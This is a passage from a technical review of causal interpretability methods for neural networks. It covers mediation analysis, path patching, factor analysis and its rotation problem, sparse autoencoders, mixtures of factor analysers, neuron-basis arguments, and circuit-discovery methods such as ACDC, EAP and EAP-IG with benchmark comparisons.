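Like some of the input-level methods mentioned earlier, their method assumes that no input causes another. This is reasonable for the pixels of an image, since someone could paint over one pixel without changing its neighbours, but it is less reasonable for facts about a person. In *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) give the example of a network that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. In the real world, status affects education and job role, education affects job role, and all three affect income. They argue that, for fairness, status should have no direct effect on predicted income, but it may have an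 indirect effect through education and job role.

An ordinary network can't distinguish direct from indirect effects between its inputs, because it has no arrows between them. If we change the input for status, the inputs for education and job role stay the same, so the indirect effect of status through them is zero. Similarly, when we replace "Dallas" with "Oakland", the other tokens don't change. The whole effect therefore counts as direct at the level of inputs, even if the network's hidden layers first represent the state and then use it to get the answer.

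Reddy and colleagues add the missing arrows between inputs. They take a causal graph of the inputs from existing knowledge and build small models that predict each input from its causes. Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the added models stay fixed while the rest of the network trains on the real data. In the second, everything trains together. The network receives predicted values for the inputs that have causes, and a penalty discourages predictions that differ from the real values.

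The researchers tested the method on artificial data in which one variable, W, affects the outcome only through two others. Their estimate of W's total effect had a typical error of 0.04, against 0.09 for the method of Chattopadhyay and colleagues. Averaged over all three inputs, the errors were 0.06 and 0.08. On real or standard datasets, the new method had the lowest average error for predicting cars' fuel economy and for a set of interacting proteins. On lung cancer data, its average error was 0.54, against 0.56 for the next best method, but its results varied so much between runs that this difference means little. The true causal graph for the car data is unknown, so the researchers drew one and checked its arrows by asking GPT-3.5, which isn't strong evidence that the graph is correct.

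Most of these comparisons concern total effects. On the artificial data, the researchers' method estimated indirect effects about as well as an existing method, slightly better on one measure of error and slightly worse on another. Predictive performance changed little on the two classification tasks and fell somewhat on the two regression tasks. The researchers choose the arrows between the inputs and training fits the strength of each arrow, so the method doesn't recover a chain that an existing network has learned.

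### Shapley values and indirect influence

The existing method in that comparison uses *Shapley values*, which come from game theory and are among the most popular ways to explain a prediction. The method adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages each input's changes over every possible order. The values therefore always add up to the total. For both gates, each path gets (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2, so Shapley values can't distinguish AND from OR here.

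They also require a decision about the inputs that haven't been added yet. There are three main options:

- *Marginal*: draw the missing inputs from the data, ignoring the known inputs.
- *Conditional*: draw them from cases that match the known inputs.
- *Causal*: draw them from the distribution that would result from setting the known inputs by intervention in the world.

Imagine that half of a population has high status and a good education, both coded as 1, and the other half has neither. Status causes education. For someone in the first half, the credit is as follows:

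| What the network's output equals | Marginal (status, education) | Conditional (status, education) | Causal (status, education) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Status | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 |

The conditional version splits the credit equally in both cases, because each input perfectly predicts the other. The causal version credits status for its influence through education, but doesn't credit education just for being correlated with status.

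Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the marginal version. They think the conditional version confuses observing with intervening, and note that it contradicts Pearl's framework even though it is the theoretical justification for SHAP, the best-known software package for Shapley explanations. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Sijben and colleagues, 2020) proposes the causal version so that explanations can include indirect effects. Reddy and colleagues object that the resulting values still aren't ordinary causal effects, because calculating them means intervening on other inputs as well as the one of interest.

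*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this the "indirect influence" debate. Some researchers think a good explanation should reveal influence through correlated inputs, while others find it paradoxical to credit an input that the network's function doesn't use. The problem with the marginal version is that it runs the network on unrealistic inputs, such as a person with high status and no education in the population above. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes researchers in risk management who reject the marginal version for this reason.

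Much of this disagreement is about which causal model people have in mind. Janzing and colleagues seem right if the question is what the network computes, because the network has no arrow from status to education. But the effect through education should count when we ask how the prediction would change if a person had grown up richer, and answering that requires a causal model of the world as well as the network.

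### Components as mediators

A neural network's connections already form a causal graph, so researchers can measure indirect effects without adding anything to the network. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied Pearl's definitions to neurons and attention heads. They gave OpenAI's GPT-2 language models prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. They measured the total effect as the change in the ratio of these probabilities when they replaced "nurse" with "man".

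The researchers measured the indirect effect through one neuron by keeping the original prompt but giving the neuron the value it had on the edited prompt. This is exactly the effect of patching the neuron. They measured the direct effect by using the edited prompt and holding the neuron at its original value. They found that a small part of the network carried much of the effect.

The same experiment on the Dallas prompt would replace a component's output with its output from the Oakland run and check whether the logit of "Sacramento" rises. If it does, the component is on some path from the city to the answer. But the measurement combines the effects of all paths through the component, so it doesn't show whether the relevant information came from an earlier component or which later components used the output.

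### Path patching

*Path patching* measures the effect that one component has through another. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used it to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. To test the route from one head (the sender) to a later one (the receiver), they did the following:

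1. They ran the model on the original sentence and saved the output of every head.
2. They ran it on a sentence with unrelated names and saved the sender's output.
3. They ran the original sentence again with the sender's output from the second sentence. They held all the other heads at their original outputs, let the MLPs recompute, and recorded the input that reached the receiver.
4. They ran the original sentence once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded one. Everything after the receiver recomputed normally.

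The outcome was the change in the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Holding the other heads fixed in the third step prevents the sender from influencing the receiver through them. But because the MLPs are recomputed, the measured effect includes routes from the sender to the receiver through any MLPs in between, as well as every route from the receiver to the output. In Pearl's terms, this is the effect along a set of paths that all pass through both the sender and the receiver.

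The researchers worked backward from the answer. They first made the logits the receiver, which revealed the heads that affect the answer directly rather than through other heads. They then made those heads the receivers and repeated the search. Later methods automate this process.

The receiver can also be only the query, key or value input of a head. Path patching can therefore measure how an earlier head affects an induction head's attention pattern through its keys, which is impossible when attention patterns are frozen.

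The two gates show why the direction of patching matters. Wang and colleagues removed information from a run that gave the right answer, which is like removing one path after x has risen to 1. This detects both inputs to an AND gate but neither input to an OR gate. Vig and colleagues inserted information from an edited prompt into an otherwise unchanged run, which detects both inputs to an OR gate but neither input to an AND gate. A path that shows no effect in one of these experiments may therefore still be part of the mechanism. The choice of replacement value can also change the result.

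*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) generalised the method to any set of complete paths. The procedure rewrites the network's graph as a tree, in which a component that lies on several paths appears as several copies. Each copy can have its own value, so a recanting witness causes no difficulty. To test whether certain paths produce a behaviour, researchers give those paths the original input and all other paths a different one. If the behaviour persists, the chosen paths were enough to produce it under these conditions. However, the number of copies grows with the number of paths.

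### Changing the weights along a path

One can also intervene on the connections between neurons. In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues took image classifiers and weakened or removed the weights from one neuron (or, in convolutional layers, one channel) to selected neurons in the next layer. Starting from the output for a class, such as the digit 3, they removed the connections of each neuron in the last hidden layer and used a t-test to see whether the output changed on average across images of that class. They counted a neuron as critical if removing its connections significantly lowered the output. They then moved back one layer and tested only the connections that led to critical neurons.

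The resulting graphs were stable when the researchers varied how much they weakened the connections, from almost complete removal to about half strength, with 98% to 100% of the neurons appearing in every run. In four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy on a class fell sharply after the researchers disabled less than 20% of its most critical neurons. Disabling half of the critical neurons affected at most 3.8% of all the neurons in a network, on average.

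These interventions measure something different from Pearl's path-specific effect, because setting a weight to zero removes everything the connection carries, while Pearl's method replaces only the part that depends on a particular change in the input. So a connection can be critical for recognising a 3 because it supplies a signal that the next neuron needs to cross its threshold, even if that signal is the same for every digit. In the t-test, even a tiny average effect becomes significant with enough images, and two connections that can replace each other may both appear irrelevant, as in the OR gate. Missing such connections is especially serious for this search because it works backward through critical neurons only. If it misses a critical neuron, it never tests the connections leading to that neuron.

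## Factor analysis: finding the variables of a chain

Path methods need a list of variables before they can measure anything. For a neural network, the list usually consists of components, but State, the middle variable of the Dallas question, may not correspond to any single component. If the network represents State at all, it could do so as a pattern across thousands of numbers in the residual stream, mixed with the patterns for other things. *Factor analysis* infers unobserved variables, called *factors*, from the way many observed variables vary together. It began in psychology with Charles Spearman's 1904 work on general intelligence.

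### From shared variation to a common cause

Suppose students who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on grammar and comprehension tests. One explanation is that a single ability affects all three scores. Suppose one extra standard deviation of this ability raises the scores by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 standard deviations. These coefficients are the tests' *loadings* on the factor. The only path between vocabulary and grammar runs back to the ability and forward again, so by Wright's rule their correlation is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Comprehension's correlation is 0.48 with vocabulary and 0.42 with grammar. A researcher sees only the correlations, but can calculate the loadings from them. For vocabulary, 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, which is the square of its loading, 0.8.

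With many tests and several factors, the model is

x = Wz + ε

Here x is the list of observed values with their averages subtracted, z is a shorter list of factors, and W is the matrix of loadings. The noise ε affects each observed variable separately. In the standard version, the factors are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and the noise is Gaussian too, with variances on the diagonal of a matrix Ψ. Since the factors and the noise are independent, the covariance of x is

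C = WWᵀ + Ψ

Ψ is diagonal, so WWᵀ has to account for all the covariance between different observed variables. We fit the model by choosing W and Ψ to make C as close as possible to the covariance in the data.

A good fit doesn't prove there is a common cause. If vocabulary affected grammar, grammar affected comprehension, and there were no underlying ability, a one-factor model would still fit perfectly, with grammar as the factor.

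In a network, x is the activation at some layer and token position, and each prompt corresponds to a student. If prompts about Dallas, Houston and El Paso raise some coordinates of x and lower others, compared with prompts about Californian cities, a factor can summarise the difference. Nobody can observe a student's ability directly, but every activation in a network is observable, and the earlier layers determine it completely. A factor in a network is therefore a summary of the activations and not an extra cause behind them, even though the factor model has an arrow from z to x.

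Factor analysis also treats variation specific to one coordinate as noise. This makes sense for exam questions, which each mean something on their own, but less so for the residual stream, whose coordinates are arbitrary.

### Chains between factors

*Structural equation modelling*, the classical way to represent a chain between hidden variables, combines factor analysis with path analysis. A *measurement model* connects the factors to the observations, and a *structural model* connects the factors to one another. LISREL, a program by the statistician Karl Jöreskog, made the method practical in the 1970s.

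For the Dallas question, let z₁ be a factor in an early layer that distinguishes Texas from California, and let z₂ be a factor in a later layer that distinguishes Austin from Sacramento. With x and y as the activations at the two layers, the model is

x = W₁z₁ + ε

y = W₂z₂ + δ

z₂ = bz₁ + u

The first two equations are the measurement model and the third is the structural model, with path coefficient b and noise u. Suppose every variable is standardised, one coordinate of x has a loading of 0.8, one coordinate of y has a loading of 0.5, and the correlation between these coordinates is 0.24. This correlation equals the product of the coefficients along the path between them, 0.8 × b × 0.5, so b = 0.6.

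This calculation assumes that the two coordinates are connected only through the two factors. This is usually false in a transformer, because the residual stream would make activations at the two layers correlate even if the layers between them added nothing to it.

The token "Dallas" could also affect both factors separately. A network that had memorised the pair Dallas and Austin, and also represented Texas, would produce a large b without any arrow from State to Capital. Telling this network apart from one with the arrow would require an intervention rather than more prompts, because a city's state and that state's capital always go together in correct text.

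### Rotating the factors

There is a further difficulty whenever the model has more than one factor. Let Q be a rotation matrix, so that QQᵀ = I. Replace the loadings W with WQ and the factors z with Qᵀz. Then

(WQ)(Qᵀz) = Wz

(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

Every observed value stays the same by the first line, and the covariance stays the same by the second. The new factors are still independent Gaussians with variance 1, so the rotated model meets all the original assumptions and fits any dataset exactly as well as the original. The data can therefore determine the subspace that the factors span, but not the axes within it.

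This matters for paths. Suppose X raises factor F₁ by 1, and Y equals F₁. There is a second factor, F₂, which isn't involved. One path of strength 1 runs from X to Y. Now rotate the factors by 45 degrees:

G₁ = (F₁ + F₂)/√2 and G₂ = (F₁ − F₂)/√2

When X goes up by 1, G₁ and G₂ each go up by 1/√2. Since Y = (G₁ + G₂)/√2, each passes on 1/√2 of its change to Y. There are now two paths from X to Y, each with strength 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 0.5, and the total effect is still 1.

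The same rotation can create paths where there were none. If X affects only F₂, while Y still equals F₁, nothing connects them. After the rotation, there are two paths that cancel:

| | Path strengths through F₁, F₂ | Path strengths through G₁, G₂ |
|---|---|---|
| X raises F₁, Y = F₁ | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| X raises F₂, Y = F₁ | 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.5 |

Both descriptions are correct. If an experimenter held G₂ constant and changed X, Y would change by 0.5. So the number of paths depends on the choice of variables as well as on the network, and anyone who reports that a behaviour runs through two paths should have a reason for their choice of variables.

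Spearman and many others objected to rotation on these grounds. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, call the method's survival an enigma because textbooks repeat the proof that all rotations fit equally well, then report that rotating the factors often makes them easier to interpret. They think a theorem by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell resolves it. Among distributions of independent variables, only the Gaussian looks the same after every rotation. If the real factors are independent and not Gaussian, the data therefore contain evidence of which rotation is correct.

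Suppose each factor is zero most of the time. A plot of the data against two such factors shows streaks along the axes, because the two factors are rarely nonzero together. A 45-degree rotation would move the streaks off the axes. The psychologist Louis Thurstone looked for such streaks by eye, and a 1958 procedure called *varimax* finds the rotation that lines them up with the axes. Rohe and Zeng applied varimax to data on which words appeared in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles, and the streaks lined up. They also prove that any variable that equals zero more than five sixths of the time has heavier tails than a Gaussian, which is the property varimax requires.

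### How other methods choose the axes

Several methods for finding variables in a network's activations differ mainly in what they assume in order to choose axes.

| Method | Main assumption | What determines the axes |
|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis | Each coordinate has its own independent noise | Nothing |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Axes are perpendicular, and each has as much variance as possible | Variance |
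| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Factors are independent and non-Gaussian | Departure from a Gaussian |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Few of a large number of features are active at once | Sparsity |

PCA gives a unique answer unless two axes have equal variance, but a concept need not lie along a direction of maximum variance. If Texas-versus-California explains slightly less variation than French-versus-English, PCA may well return mixtures of the two. Unlike factor analysis, PCA also doesn't separate shared variation from noise.

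ICA first rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, which removes the information PCA relies on. It then looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to three small language models, using a million activations from each layer. With unmodified inputs and a strict convergence standard, it converged for only two of the twelve layers of GPT-2 Small. After they normalised the length of each activation and relaxed the standard, it converged for ten. Human inspectors found many of the resulting directions readable, and the directions performed comparably to published SAEs at predicting concepts from a few coordinates.

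An SAE is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as

x ≈ b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

The vectors f are the *features*, which correspond to loadings, and the numbers a are the factors. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and having many active features. An SAE usually has far more features than the activation has dimensions, so even when the features are known, infinitely many combinations of them would add up to the same activation. The sparsity penalty therefore has to select the combination as well as the features. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concept Component Analysis* that several sparse solutions may fit equally well and that some of them may capture noise. Theorems guarantee a unique solution under ideal conditions, but limited data and imperfect training often violate those conditions.

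Liu and Han found that ICA and SAE directions only partly overlap. ICA directions often respond to a set of related tokens, while SAE features more often respond to a few particular ones. Some ICA directions don't closely match any single SAE feature. Both methods rest on plausible assumptions, so a researcher who used each to find the variables of a chain could easily get two different graphs.

### Regions with their own factors

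A single set of factors for all activations may be too simple. The differences between Texan cities might need different axes from the differences between verbs. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used a *mixture of factor analysers* (MFA), which divides the activation space into regions and fits a small factor model in each. In region k, the model is

x = μₖ + Wₖzₖ + ε

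The vector μₖ is the region's centre, or *centroid*, and Wₖzₖ is the offset from it. Given an activation, the model calculates the probability that it belongs to each region, then estimates the factors in that region.

The researchers trained twelve MFAs, each on 100 million activations from the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-2B. They trained on two layers per model and gave each MFA about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten factors per region. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the token "National", whose factors distinguished uses like sports leagues and government committees. Others were broad, such as one for film and book genres. A concept like emotion spanned several neighbouring regions.

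They then tested whether the MFA's variables correspond to causal variables inside the network. One set of tasks concerned the continent, country and language associated with an entity, which makes it fairly close to the Dallas question. Another concerned a pointer to the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. In each task, one intervenes on the supposed representation of the variable and checks whether the model's answer changes accordingly. The scores are percentages:

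| Model and variable | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma: language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma: country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma: answer pointer | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama: continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama: language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
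| Llama: country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama: answer pointer | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

DBM (desiderata-based masking) and DAS (distributed alignment search) are supervised methods, which use labelled examples to learn where to intervene. MFA beat the SAEs on all eight tasks and DBM on five. It beat DAS only on continents, and did far worse than DAS on the answer pointer. The MFA results also relied on some supervision, because the researchers used DBM to select the relevant parts of the MFA. They also trained these MFAs on the benchmark's own training data, which may have given the MFAs an advantage over any SAE trained on general text.

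Using only the centroids hardly changed Gemma's scores for continent, country and language, but reduced its score for the answer pointer from 80% to 39%. Gemma seems to encode a city's country mostly by which region the activation is in, while it encodes the pointer by the offset within a region. It might well encode a city's state the same way as its country, though the researchers didn't test states.

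To test steering, they moved activations towards a centroid while the model continued the prompt "I think that". Another language model rated the continuations for fluency and relevance to the intended concept. The median score for centroids was roughly twice that for SAE features on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, apart from weak results at one Llama layer. Prompting the model to discuss the concept worked better than any of the unsupervised methods.

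Each region is an ordinary factor model, so rotating its ten factors does not change the fit. Shafran and colleagues therefore interpret the subspace as a whole. To decide whether an offset was interpretable, they asked annotators to compare an activation's nearest neighbours in the subspace with the points farthest away, a comparison that rotation does not affect. Elsewhere in the paper, they label individual factors, such as fantasy, television and detective fiction in the region for genres. These labels look sensible, but a rotated set of factors would fit just as well and might need different ones.

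### A less favourable comparison

Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested MFA and nine other methods in *MAXBENCH*, using four models and six concepts with many instances: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. They sampled points from each method's representation of a concept, moved the model's activations towards them, and used a language model to help score the output, with a maximum score of 2. A good representation of animals should make the model mention a wide variety of animals without ruining its answer.

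On Gemma-3-1B, MFA still beat SAEs, averaging 1.40 over the six concepts compared with 0.99. But plain factor analysis, fitted to examples of the concept, scored 1.58, about the same as PCA, and a baseline that sampled in random directions around the concept's average activation scored 1.39. Most of MFA's success on this small model could therefore come from having a good centre rather than from its factors. The random baseline did much worse on the other three models, so directions matter there. MFA also failed badly on one combination of concept and model, days of the week in Llama, where it scored 0.32 compared with 1.80 for plain factor analysis.

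Factor analysis and PCA learned from examples of the target concept, while MFA learned from general text and then had to represent the concept with one region. One region represents "emotion" or "animal" poorly if such concepts cover several. The SAE representation had no centre, and Appapogu and colleagues found that adding one consistently improved linear methods. As with MFA, prompting beat every method on the larger models.

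The benchmark doesn't help choose between rotations of the axes. It samples equally in all directions within each affine subspace, so any two sets of axes for the same subspace have the same expected score.

### Neurons as ready-made variables

Neurons avoid the rotation problem. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons before this step would change the result. The network's equations therefore determine a set of axes without any statistical assumption. Researchers who use other variables usually do so because many neurons each respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation has been *superposition*, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept with its own combination of neurons.

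Researchers at Goodfire now argue that this was mostly a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he describes as a working hypothesis, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He notes that the figures depend on how weak an activation he counts and what he regards as a single thing.

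In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which reports experiments on a different Qwen model. This one is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. They set the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neuron activations to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing a neuron with a simulation based on its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it. One neuron they discuss responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes.

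This is quite good evidence that strong activations have roles that can be described. The detection test is easy, though, since a vague description may be enough to distinguish relevant passages from random text. A small rise in average error could also hide a large loss on something uncommon, such as two-step questions about capitals. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons combine unrelated things.

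Their sparsity figures come from one model, and the experiment left untouched an expert that processes every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) calculates that counting that expert raises the share of neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. In tests on 23 models that allowed the same 2.9% rise in error, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. That is a lot of variables for a causal graph, even if each one is easy to describe.

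Research outside Goodfire also supports using neurons as variables. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of variables as SAE features, and used them to trace circuits. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model activates on text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on text about the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

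However, they also found that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. A variable like State may then be a group of neurons that vary together, and finding such a group again requires something like factor analysis. Neurons also exist only inside MLPs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, partly because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, neurons may be good variables for the steps inside MLPs, but a chain from "Dallas" to "Austin" also involves information that attention heads carry between positions, which still needs some other decomposition.

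### Factors that the network doesn't use

Factor analysis and the related methods learn from recorded activations, so their results concern association, in Pearl's terms. For example, a network might represent Texas whenever a prompt mentions a Texan city, because this helps it predict words like "ranch", but have separately memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. A good factor method will find the Texas factor, which will be active on the Dallas prompt and predict the answer "Austin" very well, even though the components that produce "Austin" don't depend on it.

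Testing whether the network uses a factor requires an intervention that changes the factor from z to z′ by adding W(z′ − z) to the activation. If changing Texas to California leaves the answer at "Austin", this factor wasn't a necessary step on that prompt, though another representation of Texas may have been. If the answer becomes "Sacramento", the network can use the factor to choose a capital. The experiments on continents and countries use this kind of intervention, and are much better evidence of use than a readable label. But each tests only one variable, so they don't establish which earlier variable determined a city's country or what the network computed from the country.

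Steering is weaker evidence. Pushing an activation towards the centre of the region for animals may make a model talk about animals. But, as with a spliced run, this effect may depend on routes that contribute little when the model reads ordinary text.

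## Three ways to draw the graph: patching, attribution and statistical fitting

Suppose our variables include a Texas feature and, a few layers later, a feature that makes the model output "Austin". Whether to draw an arrow from the first to the second depends on what an arrow means, which varies by method. In a graph made by patching, it means that replacing the signal from the Texas feature to the Austin feature changes the model's output. In an attribution graph, it means the Texas feature supplied part of the Austin feature's input on this prompt. In a statistically fitted graph, it means the Texas feature helps to predict the Austin feature across many prompts.

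### ACDC: deleting arrows one at a time

Path patching tests routes that a researcher picks by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It needs a graph of the model's components, some prompts that produce the behaviour, similar "corrupted" prompts that don't, and a threshold τ. It then works like this:

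1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save every activation.
2. Start with the complete graph and go through the components in order from the output back to the input.
3. For each arrow into a component, temporarily replace what the arrow carries with its corrupted value. Measure how far the resulting predictions are from those of the full model, using *KL divergence*, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and larger for more different ones.
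4. If the divergence rises by less than τ, delete the arrow, so that it carries its corrupted value from then on. Otherwise, restore it.

The graph of heads and MLPs in GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 arrows, because the residual stream lets each component read from all the earlier ones. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 arrows, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These arrows covered all five types of component in the hand-made circuit.

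An arrow stays in the final graph if deleting it would have made too much difference, given the arrows already deleted, so the order of the tests matters. In the OR gate from earlier, either of two paths is enough to produce the output. ACDC tests one path and deletes it because the output doesn't change without it. The other path is now essential, so ACDC keeps it. Testing them in the opposite order would have kept the other one. Conmy and colleagues report a case in which the order did affect their results.

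ACDC also applies the threshold to each deletion separately, so small increases in divergence can add up. If τ is 0.01, ACDC could delete 1,000 arrows that each raise the divergence by 0.005. The total increase would be 5, which would mean very different predictions. The results also depend on the choice of corrupted values. On two tiny transformers that implement known programs, ACDC did badly with values from corrupted prompts but recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros.

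### Estimating the effects from gradients

ACDC has to run the model again for every arrow it tests. *Attribution patching* estimates the effects from a gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as an activation changes. If e is the activation that an arrow carries and L is a measure of the output, such as the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento", then the effect of patching the arrow is roughly

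(e_corrupted − e_original) · ∂L/∂e

This is a first-order approximation, which is exact if L changes linearly between the two values of e. One run on each prompt gives all the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so the amount of computation hardly depends on the number of arrows. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) calculates the score for every arrow and keeps those with the largest absolute values, a method it calls *edge attribution patching* (EAP).

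EAP gives every arrow a score of zero if L is the KL divergence from the original predictions, because this divergence is at its minimum on the original run and its gradient there is zero. Syed and colleagues avoided the problem by using measures like the logit difference, but the scores were still poor estimates of the true patching effects. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in those effects and were typically about twice as large. In one extreme case, the logit difference rose as the activation moved towards its corrupted value but then levelled off, so the initial slope exaggerated the full effect.

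EAP still did better than ACDC on two of three tasks at recovering circuits that researchers had earlier found by hand. The comparison treats those circuits as correct, but they may contain mistakes. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to remove most of the arrows and then running ACDC on the rest.

A later version, *EAP with integrated gradients* (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and original runs. One variant moves the input embeddings gradually from one to the other, and another does the same with the activations at each layer. Five steps are typical. This makes KL divergence usable, because its gradient is usually nonzero away from the original run. It also changes the results for the two gates, starting from a run in which both paths are active:

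| | Exact patching, one path at a time | ACDC | EAP | EAP-IG with many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate | 1 each | keeps both | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| OR gate | 0 each | keeps one | 0 each | 1/2 each |

EAP misses the OR gate because the gate is already at its maximum, where its gradient is zero. EAP-IG detects both paths in both cases, since the gradient is 1 along half the route from corrupted to original. But, like Shapley values, it gives two different mechanisms the same scores.

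### How the patching methods rank

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for comparing these methods. Each method ranks the arrows in a model, and the benchmark builds circuits from the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on. All other arrows carry values from a counterfactual prompt. The benchmark scores a circuit C by

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference between the original answer and the counterfactual one, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component patched. A circuit scores 1 if it matches the full model. It can score more than 1 if it omits components that push against the right answer.

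Two summary scores treat this last possibility differently. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under f as the circuit grows, so it rewards scores above 1. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between f and 1, so it penalises them. Mueller and colleagues consider CMD more useful for explaining the whole algorithm a model uses, so it is the better measure for recovering chains.

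The table gives CMD, where lower is better, for the tasks on which every method could be run. "Names" is the task about Mary and John. The last column instead gives the probability that a method ranks a true arrow above a false one in a small model trained to implement a known circuit.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
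| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The learned mask is a set of switches, one per arrow, trained to preserve the model's behaviour with few arrows on. Information flow routes connect two components if the output of one is similar to the input of the other, and involve no intervention. The inputs variant of EAP-IG did best on average across all models and tasks.

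Surprisingly, exact patching often performs worse than an approximation of it, and it even does worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. Exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. It also measures the effect of removing each arrow alone, while the benchmark removes many at once. The OR gate is an extreme case of the second problem, because exact patching gives both paths a score of zero, but the circuit fails when both are removed.

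*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes three teams' entries in a competition on this benchmark. One team averaged the scores from several methods and raised CPR on the GPT-2 names task to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. Another discarded arrows whose scores changed sign between samples of the data, and had about the same CMD as EAP-IG on most tasks. The third scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single arrows, which comes closest of the three to recovering a chain. Its CMD on the names task was very good for GPT-2 (0.02) but much worse for Qwen-2.5 (0.57).

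Results from 2026 mostly favor EAP-IG over EAP, but also suggest caution about what the benchmark measures. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the circuits EAP-IG found with 5% of the arrows had a median score of 0.90. With EAP, 17 of 59 circuits scored below 0.3, and four did no better than a model with everything patched. But the ranking can depend on the test setup. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compared methods that select whole components of GPT-2 Small on the names task and set everything else to zero. EAP scored 0.88 and EAP-IG 0.70, although both recovered the same share of the heads in the human-made circuit.

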